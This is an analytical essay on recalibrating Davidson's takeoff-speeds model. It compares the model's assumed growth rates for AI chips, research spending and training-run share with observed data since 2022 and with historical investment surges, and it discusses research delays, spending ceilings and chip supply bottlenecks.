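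Falling prices suggest that the cautious software figure is too low, but they do not provide a replacement. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year for frontier models on knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Dividing by the 49% annual improvement in chips leaves a factor of 3.4 to 6.7 a year. Some of this fall comes from competition between sellers. It also concerns the cost of running a model, while the FTM uses the fall in the cost of training one, and a developer can make a model cheaper to run by spending more on its training.

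The table compares the FTM's settings with these estimates. All figures are instantaneous yearly rates except the last row, which is in OOMs a year.

| What grows | FTM before wake-up | FTM after wake-up | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | about 20% | about 22% | about 80% since 2022; new sales about 52% since 2024 |
| Training share | about 55%, then zero from 2030 | about 75%, up to a ceiling | about 42% |
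| FLOP per dollar | about 25% | a little over 20% at first | about 40% |
| Software efficiency | about 25% | about 31% | probably above 25% |
| Effective compute | 0.54, then 0.3 | nearly 0.7, then 0.4 | 0.8 to 1.0 |

The observed figures in the first two rows use the world's total stock of AI computing power, which Epoch AI estimates has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Removing the effect of better hardware leaves about 80% for the number of chips. Training compute grew faster than the stock, by a factor of 5 ÷ 3.3 a year, which gives the 42% for the training share.

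The training share has grown more slowly than Davidson assumed. He expected developers to enlarge their runs mainly by taking a bigger part of a slowly growing supply of compute, but the supply grew very fast. At the end of 2025 the world had the equivalent of about 16 million working NVIDIA H100 chips, each capable of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Running all of them for a year would produce about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and a run the size of Grok 4's is about 0.1% of that. The share could therefore grow by another two OOMs before reaching Davidson's realistic maximum of 10%.

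If a modeller corrects only the early rates, growth will, strangely, slow as investors recognise what AI is worth. Effective compute grows by at least 0.8 OOMs a year until AI reaches the trigger, then by nearly 0.7, and later by 0.4. Growth in spending on the largest run falls from 125% to 97%. AI's own contribution to research would not make up the difference, because at 6% automation it adds only a few percentage points.

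Some of the observed growth will end for reasons unrelated to recognition. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and the trend reaches that limit around 2027. If runs stopped lengthening and developers didn't add extra chips to compensate, training compute would grow by about 0.55 OOMs a year.

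Research spending is harder to update because few companies publish figures in the form the FTM uses. NVIDIA's operating expenses, which include research, rose from $5.8 billion to $9.2 billion a quarter in the latest year. If half of that increase went to research, it would add almost $7 billion a year. The whole industry's research budget should now be about $95 billion at the FTM's early growth rate, so NVIDIA alone would have raised it by 7%, and growth of 4–5% for the industry looks too low. For software, the most striking recent figure is in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding agent use, at list prices, doubles roughly every month. But the FTM already represents work by AI through automation, so including this spending in the growth of human research labour would count it twice.

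### Three ways to reset the model

The same spending figures are consistent with either an early wake-up or ordinary growth before wake-up. Which reading a modeller chooses greatly affects the forecast, because only the second implies that spending growth will accelerate further. The modeller can lower the trigger level, raise the growth rates before the trigger, or start the simulation with wake-up already under way.

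Lowering the trigger level moves wake-up into the past while keeping Davidson's growth rates before and after it. This assumes that investors responded to AI that could readily automate much less than 6% of cognitive tasks, or to what they thought it would do later. On the best-guess curve, AI needs about 10³⁰ FLOP to do even 1% of tasks, so a wake-up in 2023, when chip sales rose sharply, requires a trigger of a small fraction of 1%. Lowering the trigger also corrects only the date of wake-up, and spending growth after it is still too slow. Had spending on the largest run grown at 97% from 2022, it would have risen from $10 million to about $480 million by 2026, a third of what the observed trend gives.

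Tests of paid work already give a reason to lower the amount of compute at which AI reaches each share of tasks, which brings the 6% mark forward. A modeller who also lowers the trigger because they think AI must be further along than the model assumes counts the same evidence twice. Only evidence about investors, such as when chip sales jumped, justifies a separate change to the trigger.

Raising the earlier growth rates keeps the trigger at 6% and treats the boom as normal growth before wake-up. Data on training compute give this reading some support. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the compute used to train the most notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, so training runs were growing very fast long before the boom in chip sales. Davidson had assumed that this trend would slow, but it did not. The sixfold jump in new computing power in 2023 is harder to describe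 as normal growth.

This reset means the later rates must rise too, since wake-up must not slow spending growth. In the original settings, wake-up raises the growth of spending on the largest run by 22 percentage points, from 75% to 97%. Adding the same step to the observed 125% gives 147%, or more than fourfold growth in costs every year. Even 125% growth cannot last long, because it would take the cost of the largest run from $1.5 billion in 2026 to over $200 billion in 2030. On the supply side, You argues that once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, increasing their computing fourfold a year would require capital spending to more than double annually. The raised rates therefore need an end date, like the 2030 date Davidson set.

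If the training share grows quickly before the trigger, it uses up room that the original settings reserve for the burst afterwards, so the modeller has to reduce the remaining room accordingly to avoid counting the same growth twice. The FTM also adds growth in GWP to growth in spending, so the modeller has to subtract about three percentage points from the observed rate because the model already includes them.

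Starting with wake-up under way means beginning the simulation in 2026, using current figures for the largest run, the stock of chips and research to date, and applying the post-wake-up growth rates from the first step, so the trigger has no effect. This assumes that recognition of AI's potential will bring no further acceleration, although spending can still speed up as AI adds to GWP. This approach also handles a sudden jump in spending best. Davidson worried that the FTM was too conservative because wake-up changes only the growth rate of hardware research, whereas the real response might include a one-off jump in spending. Chip sales did jump in 2023, and a simulation that starts in 2026 includes that jump in its starting values, so it does not need to reproduce it.

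For the same reason, the growth rates must exclude the 2023 jump. The number of chips has grown by about 80% a year since 2022, but that average includes 2023. New sales since 2024 imply growth of about 52% a year. Projecting the 2026 stock forward at 80% repeats part of the 2023 surge and gives 2.3 times as many chips after three years as projecting it at 52%. Davidson's 22% would produce an abrupt slowdown at the first step, which is a problem unless there is evidence that chip production is about to slow.

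The cumulative research total should also match the simulation's start year. A simulation that starts in 2026 with the 2022 total would repeat the years of delay before faster research spending has its full effect, and chips would improve too slowly.

A modeler can check the first two resets against events, because both still start in 2022. The simulated largest run should reach about 5 × 10²⁶ physical FLOP in 2025, and the stock of computing power should triple that year. If the run is the right size but the stock is much too small, some of the run's growth in the model is coming from a rising training share when it actually came from new chips, and the model will reach the share's ceiling too early.

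## Setting spending growth after the trigger from past investment surges

Davidson expects that after wake-up, buyers will want far more AI chips than manufacturers can produce. Spending growth would then depend less on what investors will pay than on how fast an industry can expand when demand for its product suddenly jumps. To estimate that speed, he looked at wartime arms production, American research during the Cold War and the recent growth of chip companies.

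### Why supply would be the limit

The argument rests on the gap between what AI could be worth and what buyers were spending on it. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson thinks AI could double world output more than once before it can do all cognitive tasks, and a single doubling would add about $80 trillion a year. At 22% a year, his best guess for growth after wake-up, the $20 billion market for AI chips would take almost 18 years to reach $1 trillion. Throughout that time, buyers who shared his view of AI would want more chips than they could get.

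More spending cannot quickly end a chip shortage, because a chip factory takes years to build and needs specialised machines and experienced staff. At first, the extra spending mostly raises the price of existing chips. The FTM does not include this price rise, so its spending growth rate should reflect the rate of physical expansion.

The weak point is finance, because competition may push down the price of whatever AI can do and leave AI companies with little of the value they create. Lenders could then refuse to fund bigger orders even if they agreed that AI was changing the economy. Davidson lists this among the model's limitations, noting that it does not represent anyone's incentive to invest, and he calls its assumptions about spending before and after wake-up "hacky". Electricity could also be the limit. If power supplies for data centres grew more slowly than chip production, a growth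 rate based on chip factories would be too high.

### How Davidson reached 22% for chips

Davidson calls the speed of chip production after wake-up a "thorny empirical question" that deserved more attention than he gave it. He collected four sets of growth rates and drew a narrower or more cautious range from most of them. All of these rates are instantaneous.

| Evidence | Growth rate | Range Davidson drew from it | Midpoint |
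|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of the semiconductor industry | 6–18% | 5–20% | not used |
| Revenue of TSMC | 14–29% | 15–30% | 22.5% |
| Munitions output in the Second World War | mostly 20–45% | 20–30% | 25% |
| Time to build a chip factory | 14–35% | 10–25% | 17.5% |

His best guess is the average of the three midpoints:

(22.5 + 25 + 17.5) ÷ 3 = 21.7%, or about 22%

At this rate the number of chips doubles roughly every three years.

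Davidson left out the industry's revenue because ordinary demand had held it back. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, is a better guide, since a single company can keep growing by taking customers from its rivals. It can also hire their engineers, which the industry as a whole cannot do. He expected TSMC's spending on factories and equipment to grow by 35% a year between 2018 and 2022, and took this as a sign that the company was making more chips, not just charging more for them. But its workforce had grown by only 8% a year, and he doubted that output could rise by 30% a year for long without faster hiring.

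The munitions figures show what happens when governments will pay almost anything for more output. Davidson lowered them because chips have a far more complicated supply chain than munitions, and because much of the wartime growth came from refitting existing factories, which he thought would not work for the most advanced chips.

The last row turns a building time into a growth rate. Estimates of the time needed to build a chip factory ran from two to five years. Suppose that the staff of each existing factory can help to set up one new factory in that time, while training people to run it. The number of factories then doubles in each building period:

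growth rate = ln(2) ÷ building time

If each factory takes two years to produce another, the annual growth rate is 35%, and if it takes five years, the rate is 14%. Davidson thought it optimistic to expect every factory to produce another so quickly, so he reduced the range to 10–25%.

He would be surprised if the true figure were below 10%, which seemed too low for a world doing its best to make more chips, or above 40%, which would mean doubling production in less than 21 months. He also noted that the AI chip market was already growing at about 30% a year, but gave this little weight because existing factories were probably switching from other chips to AI chips.

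Davidson's discounts affect the result more than the averaging does. The midpoints of the original ranges for TSMC, munitions and factories are 21.5%, 32.5% and 24.5%, which average 26%. Over ten years, 26% growth multiplies the number of chips by about 14, compared with nine for 22% growth. The three estimates also aren't independent, because TSMC's growth depends on how fast it can build factories.

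### Checking the cases

Davidson says the chip industry's revenue grew 18% a year between 2018 and 2020, but world chip sales fell in that period, from about $470 billion to about $440 billion. Sales then rose by about a quarter in 2021, so his figure probably includes that rebound. The error does not affect his 22% average, which leaves out the industry's revenue.

TSMC's revenue rose from $34.6 billion in 2019 to $56.8 billion in 2021. That is 28% a year as ordinary annual growth, or 25% as an instantaneous rate. Davidson's 29% is therefore probably an ordinary rate, or close to one, although the other rates in his list are instantaneous. Lowering the top of his TSMC range from 30% to 25% would reduce the final average to about 21%.

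A larger problem is that TSMC charges more for its newer chips because they perform better, and the FTM already counts better chips as growth in FLOP per dollar. Treating all of TSMC's revenue growth as growth in the number of chips therefore counts part of that improvement twice. The 8% growth in staff may be closer to the growth in physical output, although automation could have let each worker produce more.

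Output data support the munitions range well. Measured in constant prices, German output rose a little under threefold between 1940 and 1944, or about 26% a year. British and Soviet output rose a little over threefold, or about 29% a year. American output grew about 28-fold, or 83% a year, close to the 80% that Davidson mentions as an exception. The United States began with a tiny arms industry and a huge car industry to convert. After the conversion, growth fell sharply, to about 10% between 1943 and 1944. Four years of wartime growth are weak evidence that chip production can keep growing for a decade or more, as a model of takeoff may require.

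Conversion also matters more for AI chips than Davidson's discount allows. A car plant can't be turned into an advanced chip factory, but a factory that makes advanced phone processors can make AI chips on many of the same machines. AI chips do also need special memory and packaging. When Davidson wrote, they brought in less than 4% of the chip industry's revenue, so manufacturers had plenty of other production they could switch to AI chips. This helps explain why real spending on AI chips has grown by about 52% a year since 2024, well above the 40% that would have surprised him. The 22% growth rate is supposed to describe an industry expanding as fast as it can, so faster growth is evidence against it whether or not wake-up has already happened.

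Displacement cannot go on indefinitely, so a single growth rate is a poor description of the periods during and after it. As AI chips take up more of the world's advanced production, growth has to come increasingly from new factories, and the 14–35% range from building times becomes the most relevant evidence.

### Railways and solar panels

Two surges that Davidson did not use give rates on either side of his best guess. Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway in 1843 and about 6,000 in 1850:

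ln(3) ÷ 7 = 16% a year

World solar power capacity rose from about 40 gigawatts in 2010 to a little over 700 in 2020, which is 29% a year by the same method. Both figures are total installed capacity, so they correspond to the number of chips in the world, not the number made each year. Installed capacity and yearly production grow at the same rate in a long, steady expansion, but yearly production grows faster early in a surge.

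Solar power is the closer comparison. Most panels come from factories that process silicon, subsidies kept demand strong for years, and growth measured in gigawatts isn't inflated by rising prices. But panels are much easier to make than AI chips, so 29% is probably too high for a period when chipmakers have to build new factories.

The railway boom is more useful as a test of the supply argument. Parliament approved about 9,500 miles of new line between 1844 and 1847, but companies never built about a third of it because share prices collapsed and many investors could not or would not keep paying. Funding ran short even though the railways were valuable, as their backers had believed. If AI investment went the same way, chip production could grow at less than 22% a year even if factories could expand faster.

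### Hardware research at 17%

For spending on hardware research, Davidson again looked for cases where an organisation or government was trying hard to expand. The last column of the table converts his growth rates into the total increase over each period.

| Research budget | Period | Growth rate | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US federal research | 1937–53 | 11% | 6-fold |
| US defence research | 1950–62 | 15% | 6-fold |
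| US civilian research | 1950–66 | 17% | 15-fold |
| US space research | 1954–66 | 36% | 75-fold |
| NVIDIA | 2005–21 | 14% | 9-fold |
| NVIDIA | 2016–21 | 19% | 2.6-fold |
| ASML | 2016–21 | 17% | 2.3-fold |

Davidson took a range of 10–30% annual growth from the government programmes, though he thought the 11% figure for all federal research was unreliable. He took about 20% from the companies, which included ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC was an exception, as its research budget was growing by only 4–5% a year while its spending on factories and equipment rose much faster. Research spending in other fields usually grew by 2–10% a year, and he expected spending on chip research to grow by at least 10% a year after wake-up.

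He judged that the field could double every three to four years, slightly faster than most of the trends, because the reward for better chips would be enormous. If a developer plans to spend $1 trillion on computing for one training run, it is worth spending up to $500 billion on research that doubles FLOP per dollar, since the same run would then cost half as much. That is about seven times the whole semiconductor industry's annual research spending when he wrote.

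In the final step, the *Takeoff speeds report* converts its best guess of doubling every 3.5 years to a growth rate of 17%, but ln(2) ÷ 3.5 is 20%. A rate of 17% means doubling about every four years, which is how Davidson describes it in his summary. The difference is small compared with his range. He would be surprised by growth below 8%, which is not unusual for a research field, or above 35%, which would mean doubling the field in two years.

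The space programme shows how much a small starting base can raise a growth rate. If chip research grew 75-fold from $80 billion, it would reach $6 trillion a year, three times what the world spent on all research when Davidson wrote. He recognised this problem and used the space programme mainly to set an upper limit.

The estimated growth rate also depends on the dates chosen. NASA's budget rose from about $0.4 billion in 1960 to $5.9 billion in 1966, or 45% a year before adjusting for inflation. By 1970 it had fallen to about $3.8 billion, which brings growth over the whole decade down to 22% a year. Davidson's period for space research ends in 1966, at the peak, and his period for defence research begins in 1950, when the Korean War started a rapid military build-up. Those dates are reasonable for estimating how fast a budget can grow during a surge. They are less suitable for setting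 a rate that the model applies for many years, because choosing the end of a surge in hindsight leaves out the decline that follows.

These rates also measure growth in inflation-adjusted spending, but the FTM requires growth in useful research. Good chip designers are scarce, and when budgets rise quickly, companies compete for the same people. If a research budget grows by 17% a year after inflation and researchers' pay rises by 5%, the labour it buys grows by only 12%. New recruits may also be less productive than existing researchers. Davidson says he is forecasting research inputs adjusted for quality, so he should use a lower rate than the growth in budgets, unless the higher reward for better chips makes up the difference.

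Davidson cited the response to covid-19 as evidence that chip research would attract recruits. The number of papers about the disease rose almost a hundredfold between January and June 2020, as scientists from other fields began to study it. That is a growth rate of about 1,100% a year, which cannot apply to chip research. Nearly all of those scientists already had laboratories and salaries, and many could change the subject of their next paper without retraining. Davidson also doubted that the newcomers contributed nearly as much as the existing experts. The episode supports his more limited claim that skilled people will change fields when the reason is strong enough. He expected chip research to draw them from finance, physics and materials science.

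### Software research at 25%

Davidson had no historical surge in software research on which to base an estimate, so he started from the 17% for hardware. He raised it because fewer people worked on AI software, which left the field more room to grow, and because the field was already growing faster than 17%. He settled on 25%, five percentage points above his pre-wake-up rate of 20%. He would be surprised by a rate below 15% or above 40%.

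That is a small increase for an event that is supposed to change how the world values AI, and much smaller than the one for hardware research. But software researchers were already in great demand in 2022, so there was less room for wake-up to increase that demand.

Software progress just after wake-up would have been little different if he had started from 42%, the highest growth rate he had for any branch of machine learning. Faster research growth with the same efficiency gains implies lower returns to research, so his figure of 1.25 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research would fall to 0.62. If wake-up then raised research growth by the same proportion, from 42% to 52.5%, efficiency would grow by 33% a year, compared with 31% on his figures.

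The two versions would differ once AI does most of the research. At that point, better software acts like additional researchers, and progress can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips only if each doubling of research more than doubles efficiency. Returns of 1.25 meet that condition, but 0.62 is too low. A modeller who raises the growth rate of software research should therefore re-estimate the returns from the same data, or the FTM will overstate the progress researchers make.

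### The training share

The training share can grow without any new factories. Davidson describes an extreme case in which one buyer takes most of a year's output from TSMC or NVIDIA and makes the largest training run 100 times bigger.

For a growth rate, he started from the period between 2012 and 2018, when the computing used in the largest runs grew 300,000-fold:

ln(300,000) ÷ 6 = 210% a year

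He subtracted 30 percentage points for better chips and another 30 for growth in spending on chips. The remaining 150% is his estimate of the share's growth, which means a tenfold increase every 18 months. The share again started from a tiny base. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off much of the interest in deep learning in 2012, trained on only two graphics cards for less than a week.

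Davidson expected slower growth after wake-up, since engineers would have to make very large numbers of chips work efficiently on a single task. He also did not know how easily manufacturers could switch from making other chips to making AI chips. His "current wild guess" was a tenfold increase every two years (about 110% a year). He could also imagine a hundredfold increase in one year (roughly 450%) or a tenfold increase in four years (about 55% a year).

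This derivation is the source of the 110%, but Davidson's totals fit a rate of about 75%. He has effective compute growing by about 0.7 OOMs a year while the share is rising and by about 0.4 once it stops. The share therefore contributes 0.3 OOMs a year, which converts to 69% annual growth. At 110%, it would contribute almost 0.5. One of his footnotes also allows three years for the share to grow tenfold, which fits 75% but not 110%.

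Epoch's *Full Takeoff Model*, the published code for the simulation, reads its settings from a spreadsheet of conservative, best-guess and aggressive values, so the value used in any particular run can be checked there. Davidson's description of the simulation suggests the lower figure, 75%. He says that spending on the largest run, as a fraction of world output, at first grows about threefold a year. Adding 22% for chips to 75% for the share gives 2.6-fold growth, which rounds to three, while adding it to 110% gives 3.7-fold. The threefold growth that his summary gives for the share may therefore have originally described total spending on the run.

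### Using the guesses

| What grows after wake-up | Best guess | Range Davidson finds plausible | Time to grow tenfold, best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 22% | 10–40% | 10 years |
| Hardware research | 17% | 8–35% | 14 years |
| Software research | 25% | 15–40% | 9 years |
| Training share | 75% or 110% | 55–450% | 3 or 2 years |

The training share has the widest range and the least relevant historical evidence, yet it accounts for half of the growth in effective compute just after wake-up. Wars and space programmes provide almost no evidence about how quickly a company can combine the chips it can already buy. Engineers' experience with very large clusters would be better evidence, and Davidson says this question needs more empirical research.

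He also says one significant figure would suit all these rates better than two, and that he kept the second digit only to preserve the centre of his estimates. With one figure, the growth rates for chips and hardware research would both be 20%. He uses such weak evidence because the simulation needs some number, and keeping the old growth rates would also be a guess, which he considers worse given what he thinks AI could be worth. For hardware research, he says weakly relevant trends were the best he could find.

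Past investment surges give a modeller a lot of freedom in choosing a growth rate. Ending the NASA series in 1966 rather than 1970 doubles its growth rate, and a modeller can defend either date. This makes it easy, even for someone acting in good faith, to adjust the inputs until the model gives the expected answer. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander suspects that people who forecast AI's arrival keep doing this to match what everyone already expects. He worries less about forecasts of takeoff duration, because he thinks there was no popular answer for them to match.

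One protection is to test the method on years whose outcome is known. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's work compares the project to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750. The reviewer recommends running the model from 2012 to check its predictions for the following decade, but admits that Davidson probably chose some inputs with that decade in mind. The years since 2022 are a cleaner test of the growth rates. Davidson set the rate for chips too low and the rate for the training share too high. These errors partly cancel, so his forecast for spending on the largest run was more accurate than his forecasts for its parts.

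*Takeoff speeds update*, which put newer data into the FTM in 2025, starts from recent trends rather than historical surges. Effective compute had been growing about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original interactive model. If that growth continued until about 2030, each leading company would need hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres to train its next system, and roughly as much again to run that system for customers. The update considers this unlikely unless AI already seems very close to full automation, so it slows the growth of computing from 2025 and slows progress in algorithms half as much. This approach has the advantage of taking its starting rate from the AI industry itself, but the size of the slowdown is still a judgement, which past surges could help to set.

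For a simulation that starts in 2026, the two methods work best together. The recent 52% is a sensible initial growth rate for the number of chips while AI chips can still displace other products. As fewer products remain to displace, the rate should fall towards the 14–35% implied by the time it takes to build a factory. The railway and solar figures, 16% and 29%, suggest that an industry can sustain growth in that range for seven to ten years.

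The modeller should also choose the growth rates together. When Davidson randomly sampled inputs for his forecasts, he gave the growth rates of different kinds of AI investment a strong positive correlation, because whatever persuades people to pay for chips will probably persuade them to pay for research too. He also made fast growth more likely when full automation needs less computing, since spending then starts from a lower base. He suspects that he set the correlations too high, which would make the fastest and slowest takeoffs in his results too extreme. Setting them to zero would make those takeoffs too moderate, because rapid growth in chip production would then often be paired with stagnant research budgets.

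## Adding the delays and ceilings that limit the effect of new spending

In the FTM, wake-up makes research budgets grow faster, but chips and algorithms improve with the total of all research ever done. For the first years after wake-up, nearly all of that total predates it, so the faster growth has little effect. Spending on the largest training run can respond much sooner, but only up to a ceiling.

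### What a doubling of research buys

The FTM's research equation is:

growth in efficiency = r × growth in cumulative research

Here r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles once. The *Takeoff speeds report* uses 5.2 for hardware efficiency (FLOP per dollar) and 1.25 for software efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, which is 14% more for hardware and 74% more for software.

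To estimate the hardware figure, Davidson divided the growth of FLOP per dollar by the growth of cumulative spending on semiconductor research. He got 7.1 for 1970–2008 and 4.3 for 2008–2018. He took 5.2 from data on graphics processors between 2006 and 2022. The FTM lowers r towards zero as chips approach physical limits.

Recent progress looks faster than an r of 5.2 would imply. FLOP per dollar has been improving at an instantaneous rate of about 40% a year. If cumulative research has been growing at 5–6% a year, r would have to be about 7 or 8 to explain this. More likely, the budget for AI chips, which is growing faster than the whole industry's, is a better measure of research. Davidson thinks this narrower budget matters more in the short run, while companies can still adapt existing manufacturing methods to AI, and the wider budget matters more once progress requires new kinds of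 computing. He concludes that the FTM might underestimate hardware progress early on and overestimate it later.

### Why better chips arrive late

Suppose annual spending on hardware research has always grown at 5%. Cumulative spending at wake-up is then 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 times the annual level, or $1.6 trillion if the annual budget is $80 billion. If spending growth rises at that point to 17%, the rate Davidson drew from past research booms, the first year adds only about $5 billion more than 5% growth would have, or 0.3% of the cumulative total.

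After t years, annual spending is e^(0.17t), and the total grows at this rate:

e^(0.17t) ÷ [20 + (e^(0.17t) − 1) ÷ 0.17]

Multiplying by 5.2 gives the growth of FLOP per dollar.

| Years after wake-up | Annual spending | Growth of cumulative research | Growth of FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 5.0% | 26% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 7.7% | 40% |
| 8 | 3.9 | 10.5% | 55% |
| 15 | 12.8 | 14.3% | 74% |
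| Eventual rate | | 17% | 88% |

FLOP per dollar improves 3.7-fold in the first four years and 25-fold in the first eight. If spending had kept growing at 5%, the improvements would have been 2.8-fold and eightfold. If cumulative research had grown at 17% from the first day, FLOP per dollar would have improved nearly 1,200-fold in eight years, so a model without the delay greatly overstates hardware progress.

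The delay for software matters much less. Spending on software research was already growing at 20% a year, so the total spent so far equals only five years of spending at the current level, and wake-up raises the growth rate of spending only to 25%. Software efficiency grows at 25% a year at first, 29% after four years and eventually 31%. Davidson's simple calculation uses 31% from the start, which makes little difference.

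Researchers also duplicate each other's work and compete for the same equipment, so doubling a year's budget yields less than twice as much useful research. Davidson notes that this lengthens the delay. For example, suppose useful research grows only 0.7 times as fast as spending. To fit the same history, r must rise from 5.2 to 7.4, which leaves the eventual growth of FLOP per dollar at 88%. But after eight years growth has reached only 46%, compared with 55% if research grew as fast as spending.

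The FTM has a further delay between hardware research and the production of better chips, because manufacturers may have to upgrade their factories or build new ones. It also tracks the world's stock of chips separately from annual production, because faster production takes time to enlarge the stock. It has no delay between developing an AI system and using it, or between automating a job and moving the worker to another. Davidson expects AI developers and chipmakers to adopt AI quickly, because work inside these companies faces fewer regulations and less resistance from customers. Economic models of investment often represent such delays differently. *GATE*, for example, uses adjustment costs that discourage sudden increases in investment.

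### What a jump in spending would change

The FTM leaves out a one-time jump in hardware research spending at wake-up, which would shorten the delay. If annual spending doubles at once from 1 to 2, the cumulative total of 20 starts growing at 10% a year, and FLOP per dollar at 52%. Without the jump, growth takes more than seven years to reach that pace. If spending then grows at 17% a year as before, FLOP per dollar rises about 175-fold in eight years instead of 25-fold.

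Spending might well grow more slowly after such a jump. If it grows by only 10% a year after the doubling, cumulative spending also keeps growing at exactly 10% a year, and chips improve 64-fold in eight years. Total spending over the period is 44% higher than without the jump, but the improvement is 2.6 times as large, because early spending speeds up progress in every later year.

Davidson is not sure the field could productively absorb so much money that quickly, so a modeller who adds a jump should base its size on the increase in useful research rather than in budgets.

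### Ceilings on spending

Davidson limits how far each kind of spending can rise, but most of the limits differ between his documents. The times in this table are based on his growth rates after wake-up and his starting values from about 2022, with GWP held constant.

| What has a ceiling | Values given | When the ceiling takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Training share | about 10% | about 3 years per OOM of room |
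| Global spending on chips | 10% or 30% of GWP | after 28 or 33 years |
| Hardware research | 1% or 3% of GWP | after 14 or 20 years |
| Share of computing that runs AI researchers | about 10% or 20% | soon after wake-up |

The two disagreements about GWP probably have the same origin. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, a sentence that gives the ceiling on chip spending as 10% of GWP is followed by the question "Why 30%?". Davidson based the 3% ceiling for hardware research on the higher figure. He assumed that semiconductor revenue would rise towards $30 trillion a year, applied the industry's ratio of research to revenue, and halved the result because it was far above the world's total research spending. Reducing the chip ceiling from 30% to 10%, and the research ceiling in proportion, gives a research ceiling of 1%, the value in Davidson's summary. The summary also limits the largest training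 run to about 1% of GWP, which matches a training share of 10% and a chip ceiling of 10%. Ceilings of 10% and 1% are the only pair that fits the summary, and they are probably the later values.

The choice between the two ceilings rarely affects the best-guess simulation, because AI can do all cognitive tasks long before either takes effect. It matters more in a simulation that starts from current spending. Chip spending that starts at NVIDIA's late-2026 data-centre revenue of $430 billion a year would take 14 years to reach $10 trillion at Davidson's growth rate of 22%, but only six years at the recent real growth rate of 52%.

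Once spending on hardware research reaches its ceiling, it grows only as fast as GWP. Hardware progress slows more gradually because it depends on cumulative spending. With a ceiling of 1% of GWP, FLOP per dollar would be improving at about 72% a year when spending growth dropped to 3%, and still at about 48% five years later. The ceiling would rise faster in dollar terms if AI sped up economic growth.

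Once the share of computing that runs AI researchers reaches its ceiling, their number grows only as fast as the world's effective compute. Setting the ceiling at 10% instead of 20% halves their number. In the simplified research equation, this reduces total research input by 4% when AI has automated 6% of research tasks, and by 29% when it has automated half of them. Software research also needs physical computing power for experiments, and more AI researchers cannot replace that computing power.

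Gains in algorithmic efficiency may also have a limit. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that 6 to 16 OOMs of gains would remain once AI had automated AI research. At 31% a year, gaining six OOMs would take about 45 years, so this limit matters only after AI has made software research far faster.

### Why the training share gives a short boost

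Davidson's ceiling of 10% is equivalent to using 30% of the world's computing power for a four-month run, which he describes as already somewhat aggressive. The largest run in 2022 was three to four orders of magnitude below the ceiling, and he expected the gap to shrink to one or two orders of magnitude by 2030.

At a growth rate of 75% a year, a training share that starts one OOM below its ceiling reaches it in about three years. The following table combines that boost with the delays in research, but leaves out AI's own contribution to research and any acceleration in GWP.

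| Years after wake-up | Chips | Training share | FLOP per dollar | Software | Effective compute, OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 75% | 26% | 25% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 22% | 75% | 33% | 27% | 0.68 |
| 4 | 22% | 0% | 40% | 29% | 0.40 |
| 8 | 22% | 0% | 55% | 30% | 0.46 |

These figures reproduce Davidson's slowdown from about 0.7 OOMs a year to about 0.4. Better chips have begun to make up for the lost growth by year four, but still replace less than half of it by year eight. With two OOMs of room, the faster period would last about six years.

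Davidson points out that larger runs before wake-up could prevent a very fast takeoff by using up this room early. He doesn't recommend them on that basis, because a larger run might itself impress investors and bring wake-up forward by years.

The largest known run by 2025 was still about two OOMs below the ceiling, but it is doubtful that one developer could use all that room. Using 30% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 would have meant almost five million H100 equivalents working on one system. Developers also need most of their chips for other things. An author's comment on the *Takeoff speeds update* compares the $400 million that Epoch AI estimated for training GPT-4.5 with the $7 billion that OpenAI spent on computing in 2024, which puts the run at about 6% of the budget. At that share, a developer with a fifth of the world's AI chips would use only about 1% of world computing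 power on a run. To reach 10%, it would have to use half its annual computing on one system and give up much of its research and customer revenue.

A more cautious ceiling of 1% would leave one OOM of room at the end of 2025 instead of two, so the boost would end after about three years instead of six. The modeller can test both values, since there is little evidence on what share of its chips a developer would commit to one run, and most of it predates any shock on the scale of wake-up.

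### What limited chip supply in 2025 and 2026

An AI chip needs three main components. The logic chip does the calculations. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips, supplies it with data quickly. Advanced packaging joins the two on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. A shortage of any one of these can delay finished chips.

Packaging was the first major bottleneck, from late 2024 to early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. Capacity has since been catching up with demand. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites projections from the market research firm TrendForce that the packaging shortfall at TSMC, the main supplier, would narrow from about 20% in early 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year. But waiting times for AI chips did not fall, because HBM had become the scarcer component.

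Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and the end of 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%. This also suggests a memory shortage, but it is weaker evidence than the waiting times because newer chips may simply contain more memory.

Production of AI logic chips has much more room to grow. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. Manufacturers can therefore keep switching logic production from phones and computers to AI. They have almost no packaging or HBM left to divert from other customers, so increasing the supply of those components requires building new capacity or converting factories that make ordinary memory.

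*American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips*, published by the Washington think tank CNAS in May 2026, called chip production a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing. Demand for chips still exceeded supply in November, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Electricity may later limit the largest training runs. The *Takeoff speeds update* expected training a frontier system in 2027 to need between hundreds of megawatts and a few gigawatts. It considered this feasible but saw significant obstacles to using 10 to 100 times as much computing.

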